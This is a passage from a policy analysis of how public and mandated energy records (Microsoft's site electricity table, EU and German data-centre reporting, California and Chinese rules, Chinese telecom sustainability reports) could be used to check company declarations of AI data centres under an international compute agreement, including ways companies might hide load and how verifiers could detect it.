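### Scoring estimates of three Microsoft locations

In July 2026 Microsoft published its electricity use by location for the first time, as Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* notes. Outsiders have made estimates for at least three of the locations, but only the one for Cheyenne, Wyoming, can be tested fairly cleanly against Microsoft's figures.

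Guidi and colleagues' study came out in June 2026, a month before Microsoft's table. It lists two hyperscale data centers in Wyoming with a combined use of 1.22 TWh in the central case. Microsoft reported 1.09 TWh for Cheyenne, so the estimate was 12 percent too high. The periods covered by the two figures overlap for ten of twelve months.

The study does not name its Wyoming sites, but they are probably Microsoft's. Baxtel's *Cheyenne Data Center Market* lists Microsoft as the main operator in the city, and Tom's Hardware's *Power usage in Wyoming AI data center could eclipse consumption* describes Meta's data center there as unfinished. However, Baxtel lists eight Microsoft sites, while the study has two. The study's figures imply about 120 MW for each Wyoming entry in a building of about 18,000 square meters, which is four times the sample's average power density. This suggests that each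 entry combines the capacity of several buildings with the floor area of one.

Microsoft reported an average of 109 MW for Phoenix, Arizona, which must include more than the campus west of the city covered by Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* (2026). *Microsoft Goodyear* puts the campus's IT power at 40 MW until mid-January 2025 and 81 MW from then until September, which averages 59 MW over Microsoft's fiscal year. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) gives Microsoft's PUE as 1.17, so the campus would have averaged only 69 MW even at full power all year.

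Cleanview's *Data centers in Arizona* (2026), a tracker built from permits, lists another Microsoft campus in El Mirage with 171 MW. Goodyear's 59 MW is IT power, so it has to be converted to facility power before the two figures are added. Using the facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.3 that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes as typical, the two campuses total about 247 MW. But the El Mirage figure is from November 2026, and the campus may have been smaller during the fiscal year.

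No estimate with a published method turned up for Boydton, Virginia, the largest location in Microsoft's table. DC Hub's *Microsoft Azure East US (Virginia)* gives 500 MW without explaining the source of the number, and it places Boydton in the Northern Virginia market although the town is near the state's southern border. Cleanview's *Boydton Campus* names a 921 MW campus near Richmond as Virginia's largest in operation, which implies only that no single Microsoft campus in Boydton is larger.

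The next table applies the same assumption to all three locations, an average load of 48 to 70 percent of capacity.

| Location | Estimated facility capacity | Predicted average load | Average load from Microsoft's table | Actual load as a share of estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 240 MW | 115–168 MW | 125 MW | 52% |
| Phoenix | 247 MW | 119–173 MW | 109 MW | 44% |
| Boydton | 500 MW | 240–350 MW | 355 MW | 71% |

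Two of the three results fall just outside the predicted range, one on each side, so the errors largely cancel when the locations are added. At the central value of 58 percent, the method predicts 572 MW for all three, and Microsoft's total is 589 MW. With only three locations, and such a weak source for the largest, this close match could easily be luck, although the emissions method showed the same pattern.

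The date of a capacity figure can matter more than the assumed load. Cleanview now gives 285 MW for what appears to be the same Goodyear campus. Adding that to El Mirage's capacity and assuming a 58 percent load would give 264 MW for Phoenix, more than twice what Microsoft used in the fiscal year. Cleanview's figure is close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 202 MW of IT power, which would be 242 to 283 MW for the whole site. But both groups use permits and satellite images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used different sources.

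### Criticism and replies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds the leading satellite-based models hard to reproduce. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its model to companies and does not publish it. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the federation objects that it doesn't explain how to analyze the images.

Epoch's current documentation partly answers this objection. It shows which features distinguish a data center from a warehouse, gives the formulas and error rates, describes Epoch's mistake at Fairwater, and links to the calculations for individual sites. An outsider could repeat the arithmetic but would need experience to tell a condenser from a cooling tower.

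Disagreements are also hard to settle when a model is private, because outsiders can't compare the assumptions behind each estimate. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. If New Carlisle has Amazon's standard buildings, Epoch's cooling model would not have helped there either.

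The academic study has a similar weakness. The researchers' contract with Baxtel prevents them from publishing the names or coordinates of the sites, so nobody else can confirm the match in Cheyenne. They have published their code, totals by state, and a set of invented sites for testing the code.

Guidi and colleagues also criticize a common shortcut for estimating load from capacity, which applies the servers' average power use, as a percentage of their maximum, to the whole facility. LBNL's figures imply that this percentage is about 66 for hyperscale servers. A whole facility draws a smaller share of its capacity because designers size its electrical equipment for the hottest day, then add a safety margin and room for more servers. According to modeling that the study cites, the shortcut overstates the average load by 9 to 18 percentage points. The study uses 66 percent only as one of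 its higher scenarios, for comparison with earlier work.

The researchers tested a second shortcut, predicting capacity from a building's floor area, climate and grid region. In repeated trials on sites with known capacity, the predictions were off by 10 MW on average, and the average site had a capacity of only 40 MW. These errors had little effect on the study's totals, because only six of the 403 sites needed such a prediction. They would matter much more to an estimator who had only satellite images of the roofs.

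Better disclosure would make many of these assumptions unnecessary. Latitude Media reports that a Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study, which used IEA data to calculate the industry's average water efficiency, called on operators to "urgently" publish more detailed water and energy figures. Brandon Oyer, who heads energy and water for AWS in the Americas, is willing to disclose total water volumes but considers them "just big numbers" and prefers an efficiency ratio. Analysts need the totals because they can't calculate load from a ratio alone.

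## Compulsory energy reporting and its exemptions

Companies produced most of the records discussed so far voluntarily and could stop. A few governments now require reporting. The EU requires the most data, including almost every figure an estimator would want about a site, but it publishes only totals and averages.

| | EU | Germany | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Data-center operators | Data-center operators | US companies doing business in the state | Large energy users of any kind |
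| Threshold | 500 kW of installed IT equipment | 300 kW of IT connection capacity | More than $1 billion in annual revenue | About 81,000 MWh a year, or half that if the authorities choose |
| What they report | Energy, water and equipment at each site | Much the same | Emissions of the whole company | Energy use and efficiency |
| Who sees it | The Commission and the host country | A federal register, and the public in part | The public | The government |
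| Penalty | Up to each member state | Fines of up to €100,000 | Up to $500,000 a year | Up to 50,000 yuan |
| Exempt | Defense and civil protection | EU law does not require defense sites to report | Government bodies and nonprofits | Secret projects, from the energy review before construction |

### What European operators report

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), known as the Energy Efficiency Directive, establishes the EU's duty to report, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. By 15 May each year, operators report on the previous calendar year, separately for each location. They name the site's owner, operator and municipality, and give its installed IT power, total energy use, IT energy use and water intake. They also state how much renewable energy came from certificates, PPAs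 and plants on the site.

Someone with access to these reports could skip most of the assumptions that outside estimators make. Suppose a site reports 50 MW of installed IT power and, for one year, 300,000 MWh of IT energy and 360,000 MWh in total. Its PUE is then 1.2, its average IT load is 34 MW, and its IT equipment draws an average of 68 percent of its rated power.

The 500 kW threshold is also low enough to cover small AI sites. At 2,090 W of IT power per chip, about 240 of Nvidia's GB200 chips would reach it. A group of 5,000 H100s, the size that Scher and Thiergart worry could join a distributed training run, would exceed it many times over.

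The reports give less information about what kind of computers a data center contains. Operators have to report their servers' capacity, but the rating comes from a benchmark for ordinary servers, and operators may look it up in a table by the processor's part number. They don't have to count AI chips. At colocation sites, the landlord files the report and may collect its tenants' data anonymously, so the database need not show whose servers they are.

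Data centers used for defense or civil protection don't have to report. The exemption depends on the site's use, so it can cover a building that a private company runs for a defense ministry. A cloud region that serves the military among many other customers presumably has to report, because the directive exempts providers only if they serve these purposes "exclusively". The 2024 regulation contains no procedure for claiming the exemption. A site missing from the database may be exempt, late or breaking the rules.

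### Who sees the figures, and how many are missing

The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those for sites on its territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. For each country and for the EU, the public gets the number of reporting sites, their combined energy use, water use and installed IT power, and their average efficiency ratios. The largest size category is "over 10 MW", which includes both a 12 MW site and a 500 MW campus.

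National totals could still reveal a single campus's load in a small country. Averages by type or size appear only for groups of at least three data centers, but the regulation sets no such minimum for national totals. If a country's total rose by 0.6 TWh in the year after its only large campus opened, the campus might be drawing about 68 MW. The estimator would first have to check that the rise didn't come from older sites reporting for the first time.

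About 770 facilities, or 36 percent of those eligible, took part in the first round of EU reporting, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Commission considers only 80 percent of the reported data accurate and reliable, according to Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026). Operators could also leave out their energy use in that round if they explained the technical reasons.

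Compliance in 2026 is unclear. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites an unnamed Commission official as saying that only half of the 770 data centers required to report had done so this year. But 770 is the number that reported in the first round, and more were required to. If half of all eligible sites reported this year, the count would be about 1,070, a clear improvement on the first round. If half of 770 did, it would be 385. Until the Commission publishes the count, there is no good basis for treating the EU total as a measure of all European data centers.

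### The dispute over secrecy

The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, already limited publication to aggregated data. In early 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article. The article classed all information about individual sites as commercially confidential, which would exempt it from freedom-of-information requests. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final regulation contained the article almost word for word. An EU official told them that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and adopted a text that reflected them.

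The companies have a reasonable commercial argument for withholding these figures. A site's energy use tells competitors how fast it is filling up, and if a building has only one tenant, the landlord's figures reveal that tenant's use. A supplier or landowner who knows that a company is short of capacity can also ask for a higher price. The security argument is that a public list of sites and their sizes would help someone planning sabotage.

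Neither argument justifies keeping everything secret. Meta has published electricity use by site, with figures going back to 2020, and Microsoft published its own list by location in July 2026, so it is hard to argue that a year-old annual total for an owned site is always a trade secret. The trade-secret argument is stronger for leased sites, which both companies leave out of their lists. As for security, satellite images already show the location and rough size of large data centers. The level of backup for power and cooling, which operators must also report, would be much more useful to a saboteur than energy use. A regulator could withhold the backup levels and publish the energy use.

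Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, wants such decisions made case by case. She and nine other legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the blanket clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* argues that the clause appears to contradict the directive it is supposed to implement. According to the regulation's own introduction, operators should make the required information public.

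In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies AI's environmental footprint at VU Amsterdam, says that researchers have to "bend over backward" to get any numbers.

People close to the matter say the Commission privately worries that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. That could happen, but nearly two-thirds of eligible sites failed to report in the first round even with confidentiality guaranteed. Fines would probably improve compliance more than confidentiality does, but the 2024 regulation doesn't include any.

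For a verifier, the secrecy matters less than the low compliance, because governments already hold the secret figures. But the Commission and member states have to keep them confidential, so an agreement on AI computing would probably need its own legal basis for sharing them with an international body.

### What the new labels would add

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a second regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give each reporting site a public label like those on refrigerators. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, had two months to examine it. The rules take effect 20 days after official publication, so they were unlikely to be in force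 before mid-December.

Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes A to G grades for PUE and WUE and gives August 2027 as the date for the first labels. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the March draft, would loosen the confidentiality clause only for information on the label, and energy use in MWh would stay confidential. According to draft annexes from the European Commission (2026), the label would include the site's name, operator, type and location.

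Even so, a public list of sites and operators would be useful to anyone checking whether a declaration is complete. The WUE grade could also help where a site's water use is public. Grade C means 0.2 to 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, so for a site that takes in 60 million liters a year:

60 million liters ÷ 0.4 = 150 million kWh, an average IT load of 17 MW

60 million liters ÷ 0.2 = 300 million kWh, an average IT load of 34 MW

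The range is wide, but the water figure and the ratio would at least cover the same site, unlike Amazon's company-wide figures. For grade A, which runs from 0 to 0.1, the method gives only a minimum load.

The March draft also states that the defense exemption applies wherever in the EU the site is, so one member state's military data center in another member state would not appear. The figures behind the labels might not be audited either, since the draft lists partial certification or auditing only as a possible topic for a later review.

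### Germany

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 goes further than EU law. Its threshold is 300 kW, and it requires operators to publish site information, with protection for trade secrets, as well as send it to the federal register. An estimator can therefore check the operator's website too. Operators that serve outside customers must also tell each one how much energy use is attributable to it. A verifier with access to those statements would know which tenants accounted for a colocation site's load.

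The parties that formed the government in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what EU law requires, which could remove these extra provisions and raise the threshold to 500 kW.

### California

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, requires companies to report their emissions but not their electricity use. They must report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027, following the GHG Protocol. The state's Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline and said it would not penalize incomplete first reports from companies that made a good-faith effort. Business groups are challenging the law in court. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a companion law on climate risk while the case continued, but it left SB 253 in force.

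The law adds little information about Google or Meta, which already publish more than it requires. It matters more for private companies, because an AI developer with over $1 billion in revenue has to report even if it has never published a sustainability report. An estimator can then use the same emissions method as for Amazon.

For a developer that rents its computing, Scopes 1 and 2 cover mostly offices. The emissions from rented servers belong in Scope 3, mixed with those from everything else the company buys. Until 2030, the state can penalize a company over Scope 3 only for failing to file. The maximum fine of $500,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, so its reputation is probably a stronger reason to comply.

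### China

China has no equivalent of the EU's data-center database. Under its Energy Conservation Law, as amended in 2018, any organization that uses energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year must report to the authorities annually. At the official conversion rate of 0.1229 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour, that is about 81,000 MWh, or an average of 9.3 MW. With a PUE of 1.2 and servers drawing 70 percent of their rated power, an organization could run about 5,300 GB200s before reaching the threshold. The authorities can also require reports from organizations that use at least half that much energy.

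Operators also need an energy review before building a large project. The 2023 version of the review rules exempted projects involving state secrets.

In July 2025 the government set a green-power share of 80 percent for new data centers in its national computing hubs, the regions where it wants large data centers to go. Operators show compliance with certificates that each cover one MWh. A site with a steady load of 100 MW would need about 700,000 a year. An official who saw 700,000 certificates for one site could infer a load of at most 100 MW, but only if the operator had met its quota. For 2025 the government planned only to monitor the share, with no consequences for missing it.

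### Surveys in the United States

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, can require companies to answer its surveys and seek fines if they refuse. Its utility survey groups data centers with shops and offices as commercial customers. Its power plant surveys cover grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more, so they could miss a gas plant that supplies a data center without being connected to the grid.

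In January 2024 the EIA tried to survey one kind of data center directly. It used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, a judge halted the survey, and the EIA agreed to destroy the data it had collected. The dispute was about procedure, so it doesn't show that a survey with proper notice would fail.

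In March 2026 the EIA announced voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and Northern Virginia. Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren urged it to require annual reports nationwide. A voluntary pilot can test whether operators understand the questions and can answer them, but operators with something to hide can decline.

### Matching electricity by the hour

The GHG Protocol is a private standard, but SB 253 makes companies follow it, so the revision of its Scope 2 rules could affect compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones. The proposed market-based method would count a certificate only if the plant generated the power in the same hour as the site's consumption and in a market from which that power could plausibly reach the site. The location-based method would use more precise grid factors where available.

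Take a data center with a constant load of 100 MW and a contract for a 400 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25 percent. Over a year, both come to 876,000 MWh, so the company can report zero market-based emissions today. Suppose the farm covers the whole load for eight hours a day and none of it in the other sixteen. Hourly matching would leave 584,000 MWh uncovered. If uncovered power counts as 0.5 tonnes per MWh:

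584,000 MWh × 0.5 = 292,000 tonnes

An estimator who knew the 0.5 could reverse the calculation and get 584,000 MWh, an average of 67 MW. That is a minimum for the load, whereas today's figure of zero gives no information about it.

Contracts would also become better evidence of location, because a company could no longer use a solar farm in Texas to cover a data center in Virginia, as the present rules allow. If companies published their results for each market, as Google does for its hourly matching, outsiders could see roughly where the load was. They would learn less about when it ran, because the proposal requires companies to calculate by the hour but not to publish the hourly figures. A company without hourly meter data could also use an assumed load profile, and if that profile were flat, outsiders would learn nothing from the result about the actual timing.

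The proposal's first consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026. It included possible exemptions for smaller users and protection for existing contracts. That protection could matter a great deal because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already hold well over 100 GW of contracts. If the final standard lets them keep counting those contracts by the year, their market-based figures could stay close to useless for many years after the rules change. After another consultation in 2027, the final standard is due at the end of 2028.

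The EU's label would introduce a similar compromise sooner. In the July draft that Linklaters summarizes, the basic indicator for certificates does not require time-matching, while a stricter indicator counts only time-matched certificates from new plants. A site that scored high on the first and low on the second would be relying on annual certificates, existing plants or both, but neither score would show the site's load.

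## Checking a company's declaration against its energy records

Suppose an agreement on AI computing requires companies to declare the location, number of chips and power capacity of each of their large AI data centers. A verifier would want to know whether a company has described those sites correctly and whether it has left any out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same two questions. It takes them from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries' declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete.

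Few energy records help equally with both:

| Record | Is a declared site described correctly? | Is a site missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity by site | Good evidence: an average load to compare with the declared chips | No help if the company also leaves the site off this list |
| Company-wide electricity | Little help, because it combines many sites | Some help if the missing site is very large |
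| Utility filing or air permit | An upper limit on part of the site's supply | Good evidence where one exists, because it names a place |
| PPA | Little help unless it names the site | Little help, because most plants supply a whole grid |
| EU site report | Very good evidence, but confidential | Some help, if the operator reported a site to the EU and omitted it from the declaration |

Scher and Thiergart describe a check on declared sites that they call "power accounting". Inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with the site's actual draw. Say a company declares 50,000 H100s at a site with a PUE of 1.17. At full rated power they would need about 85 MW, so if the site averages 110 MW, at least 25 MW is going to something else.

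A lower reading proves much less. If the declared chips average 60 percent of their rated power, they need only 51 MW, and the company could run another 20,000 H100s at full power without raising the site's average above 85 MW. Scher and Thiergart also expect the comparison to be difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI servers and ordinary ones, as many of Google's sites probably do.

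Baker and colleagues point out that a company intent on cheating will choose whichever violation the verifier is least likely to detect, so excellent meters at the declared sites are little use if the company can put its chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about. If the agreement only capped how much computing a company may own, Baker and colleagues think the verifier could ignore what the chips are doing and focus on finding undeclared ones.

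### What the verification literature relies on

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without another's permission. The country could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with devices, then convert the energy into a rough number of computing operations. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

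Wasil and colleagues cite as precedent economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use to see whether the growth was exaggerated. This comparison works only if the energy data are more trustworthy than the claim they test. A sustainability report comes from the same company as the declaration, and Wasil and colleagues do not propose using such reports.

Scher and Thiergart want intelligence agencies to search power grids and off-grid generation for undeclared data centers. They think looking for data centers may work if an agreement covers only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. A site with 5,000 H100s uses as much power as about 5,500 US homes, which is probably too little to reveal it. They would rather track the chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make them.

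Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to be able to catch violations by itself:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors near the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues keep financial audits, suppliers' documents and public information separate from the six, on a list of 15 supplements they consider too narrow or too easy to get around. Sustainability reports and PPA announcements would belong on that list. The researchers also considered accounting for electricity instead of chips, but electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to look into a lot of unrelated activity.

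In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, five of which include power monitoring. They consider company documents more useful than the others do, mainly for tracing chips to their owners. By their count, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner but had located the sites of only 15 percent. Epoch was only looking for large sites, however, and its latest coverage estimate is 46 percent of working computing capacity. Public records seem much more useful for identifying who has the chips than for locating them.

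### The smallest cluster that company totals could show

A cluster that draws 130 MW all year, about what the servers for 100,000 H100s need, uses 1.14 TWh. A 1 GW cluster uses 8.76 TWh. The table compares both with the companies' latest figures, using the estimate of 24.9 TWh for Meta in 2025.

| Compared with | 130 MW cluster | 1 GW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers, total | 2.7% | 21% |
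| Google's data centers, one year's growth | 10% | 74% |
| Microsoft, total | 3.1% | 24% |
| Microsoft, one year's growth | 16% | 122% |
| Meta, total | 4.6% | 35% |
| Meta, one year's growth | 18% | 136% |
| Microsoft's Boydton location | 37% | 281% |

Whether a verifier would notice the cluster depends on how well they can predict the rest of the company's load. Microsoft's growth has been the steadiest, but predicting it from the previous year's rate still gives an error of up to 7 percentage points, or about 300 MW. Google's growth rate has lately changed by 10 or 11 points a year, or around 500 MW. A 130 MW cluster would therefore be indistinguishable from ordinary variation at either company. For Amazon, the range estimated from emissions is 1.7 GW wide, so even a 1 GW cluster could fit inside it.

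A 1 GW cluster that ran all year should be noticeable in the energy records of Google, Microsoft or Meta. But if it opened on 1 October, it would add only about 250 MW to that year's average load, again too little to stand out. Short training runs are even harder to see. A three-month run on the 130 MW cluster would use 0.28 TWh, or 0.7 percent of Google's total.

An agreement that stopped most new construction might lower these thresholds, because the companies' growth would be smaller and easier to predict. More efficient chips would make verification harder. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, computing that needs 130 MW today would need about 32 MW in three years.

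### What site-level reporting buys

Reporting by site makes the same cluster much easier to see. Of the 29 locations Microsoft lists, 23 average less than 130 MW, so the cluster would more than double the load at any of them. In Dublin, which averages 149 MW, it would add 87 percent.

A verifier who knows a site's capacity might expect its average load to be 48 to 70 percent of that capacity, the range used earlier for Cheyenne, Phoenix and Boydton. As a rough threshold, an extra load of up to 22 percent of capacity could then go unnoticed, which is 110 MW at a 500 MW site and 11 MW at a 50 MW site. This is much lower than the 300 to 500 MW threshold for company totals, and a verifier with several years of figures for the site could probably detect even smaller loads.

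This only helps with sites on the list. Microsoft has 2.4 GW of load with no published location, enough to power 18 clusters of 130 MW each. The small locations that Microsoft owns but leaves out could together draw up to 18 MW, enough for nearly 11,000 H100s. Omitting them is sensible in an environmental report but would be a serious gap in an agreement that covered clusters of a few thousand chips.

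Site-level reporting therefore mainly helps check whether declared sites are described correctly. It would also help find missing sites if the agreement required companies to list every site, leased or owned, and the entries to add up to an audited total. A company that left out a 130 MW cluster would then have to explain an annual gap of 1.14 TWh between its listed sites and the audited total.

Grid operators could find loads far smaller than the 300 MW threshold for Microsoft's total. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kW with cooling, less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold. A cluster that small would still look unusual on its own commercial meter because it runs day and night, while most businesses close overnight.

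Hiding a cluster behind the meter of a larger business would work better. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, and counts about 235,000 possible US hosts for a cluster of this size. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 such clusters. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them within two years, if inspectors never miss a cluster at a site they visit. All of this requires meter data that the verifier can trust, which Parshall assumes for monitoring within one country but a government checking on a rival couldn't.

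### How companies might shade the figures

Investors and climate programs already give companies some reason to report low electricity use, since lower use means lower emissions and fewer certificates to buy. But a company gains little today from concealing a particular data center, whereas under an agreement, a company above its limit could gain a great deal by doing so.

A company that wanted to hide data-center load might not have to lie about it. It could lease buildings or rent computing from a cloud provider, so that the load would not appear in a location table like Microsoft's. It could also stop publishing whatever the law doesn't require. Companies do all of these things for ordinary commercial reasons, so a verifier could not treat them as signs of cheating.

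A company could falsify its breakdown of electricity use by location without changing the audited total. Spreading the electricity use of a 130 MW cluster across Microsoft's 29 locations would raise the entries by an average of 7 percent. Deloitte's review would probably not catch this, because it does not cover the location table.

Comparing a false electricity figure with other figures in the same report might not expose it either. Microsoft calculates its emissions from its electricity use, and where it has no water data for a site, it estimates water use from electricity as well. Those figures would agree with the false one because they came from it. Water bills would be a better test.

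Companies might also overstate their load. If the agreement set each company's limit as a share of its existing capacity, every company would want to look as large as possible in the baseline year.

### What could keep the figures honest

Auditors would be more useful if the agreement changed their instructions. In its letter, Deloitte contrasts its review of Microsoft with an "examination", which involves substantially more work and gives a higher level of assurance. The agreement could require an examination that covers the location table, and set the criteria for it. But the auditors would probably still start from the company's own list of sites, so they might never see a bill that a landlord or an obscure subsidiary pays.

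Utilities' billing records are probably the best check on a company's declaration. A utility measures power to charge for it, so it loses money if a meter reads low. With access to these records, a verifier could list every large customer in an area, whatever name is on the contract, and ask what each one does with the power.

The utility can also compare the electricity entering an area with the total on its customers' meters there. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, British Columbia's utility, did this to find cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 GWh a year. The theft averaged 97 MW, less than the 130 MW cluster, and was spread over some 4,000 sites at its peak. BC Hydro eventually cut it by more than 80 percent.

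However, utilities often have to keep customers' data confidential, as Entergy does with Meta's usage in Louisiana, so the agreement would have to give verifiers a right to see the data. A company that generates its own power may not have a utility bill. If the government under suspicion owns the utility, the utility's records are not independent.

A false declaration may contradict the filings of other companies, since the power plant's owner, the landlord and the gas supplier all keep their own accounts. Parshall similarly argues that a factory hiding a cluster behind its own generators would have to sell less power to the grid or make less of its product, and that grid operators' settlements or production statistics would reflect the change. But most public filings by a data center's suppliers give contracted capacity or revenue, so they are more likely to raise a suspicion than to settle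 it.

Legal liability is a weaker check on false declarations than it sounds, because executives who mislead investors usually face fraud claims only over something that matters to investors. Electricity for the 130 MW cluster might be too small an expense to matter. At the $83 per MWh that Talen expects from Amazon, it would cost about $95 million a year, or 0.03 percent of Microsoft's revenue. The chips would be much harder to hide in the accounts, because 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each.

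The agreement would need penalties of its own. Parshall gives a standard formula for when a rational actor cheats:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

The maximum penalty under California's climate disclosure law is $500,000. If cheating were worth $1 billion, a company facing that penalty would cheat unless it thought its chance of being caught was at least 99.95 percent. With a penalty of $9 billion, a 10 percent chance would be enough to deter it. No check on energy records is close to 99.95 percent reliable at catching cheating, so fines on the scale of today's reporting laws would do almost nothing to deter it.

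### When the records and the declaration disagree

A mismatch will usually have an innocent explanation. A single letter might clear up the unexplained drop at Meta's New Albany site, for example. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the site, and then demand more intrusive checks if doubts remain. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the company switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

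Public records are a good place to start checking a company's declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share with international verifiers. Published company figures are even easier to share. A country without spy satellites can read them, and a government can ask about a discrepancy without revealing a secret source.

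## State-owned and military operators

Google and Microsoft publish their electricity use largely because investors, customers and climate programs ask for it. An army or intelligence agency has no shareholders and no customers who choose it for low emissions. If outside pressure were the whole explanation, state-owned companies with outside shareholders would publish about as much as private ones.

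China's three big telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run data centers alongside their phone networks. All three are listed in Hong Kong, where the exchange requires environmental reporting. A state-owned parent holds about 69 percent of China Mobile, yet the company's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives its electricity use for three years. China Telecom's *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report* gives two years of electricity use.

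| 2025 | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 65.3 TWh | 29.3 TWh | About 26 TWh (from emissions) |
| Average load | 7.5 GW | 3.3 GW | 3.0 GW |
| AI computing capacity | 92.5 EFLOPS | 46 EFLOPS | 45 EFLOPS |
| H100s with the same capacity | 93,000 | 46,000 | 45,000 |
| IT power of those H100s | 136 MW | 68 MW | 66 MW |

One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. China Mobile counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit rate. The table is based on the assumption that the other two companies also count 16-bit operations.

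The estimate of China Unicom's electricity use divides its reported emissions of 13.8 million tonnes by China's average emission factor. China Mobile and China Telecom both apply a national factor to all their electricity, so the method can recover a company's total use but can't show where the electricity is used. It gives 66.0 TWh for China Mobile, which is 1 percent too high, and 25.3 TWh for China Telecom, which is 14 percent too low because the company subtracts its green power before calculating emissions. The China Unicom estimate could be too low for the same reason.

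### Separating data centers from phone networks

China Mobile and China Telecom do not list data centers separately in their electricity tables. The AI chips in the table above would account for only about 2 percent of each company's load, or 4 percent if Chinese chips need twice as much power as H100s. A cluster of 90,000 AI chips can therefore go unnoticed in China Mobile's total, even though the company has reported everything its investors ask for.

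*Mobile Net Zero* (2025), a report by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, estimates that operators in Greater China used 115 TWh of electricity in 2023, about 20 TWh of it in data centers. The data-center share is therefore roughly 17 percent, an average load of about 2.3 GW.

China Mobile's claims about energy savings allow a more specific estimate. The company reports that PUE at its 55 large data centers fell by 1.4 percent, "equivalent to annual electricity savings of 120 million kWh". If it calculated the saving as 1.4 percent of what those centers use, then:

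0.12 TWh ÷ 0.014 ≈ 8.6 TWh a year, an average of about 980 MW

Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.9 to 9.3 TWh. That is around 13 percent of China Mobile's electricity, which is reasonably consistent with GSMA's 17 percent because the company also has smaller data centers.

The same trick works on single sites. GSMA's *China Telecom*, a case study, describes a computing center that cut its PUE by 0.06 and saved 712 MWh in a year. Its IT equipment therefore used about 11,900 MWh, an average of 1.4 MW, which is enough for some 900 H100s. The name, China Telecom Central Intelligent Computing Center, would have suggested something much larger. (The saving might cover only part of the site.)

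Changes over time also provide limited evidence of data-center load. According to GSMA's *China Mobile*, the company's base stations used 2 percent less energy in 2024, while its total electricity use rose by 1.85 TWh. Electricity use elsewhere in the company must therefore have risen by at least that much, an average of 211 MW, but this includes telephone equipment rooms and offices as well as data centers.

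Capacity figures are easier to find than electricity figures and much easier to misuse. TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025* gives the company's data-center capacity as over 1.5 million standard racks. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so this is over 3,750 MW of IT capacity. The company's 55 large data centers have a combined average IT load of about 760 MW, roughly a fifth of that. Smaller sites will account for some of the difference, but many of the racks are probably empty or lightly used.

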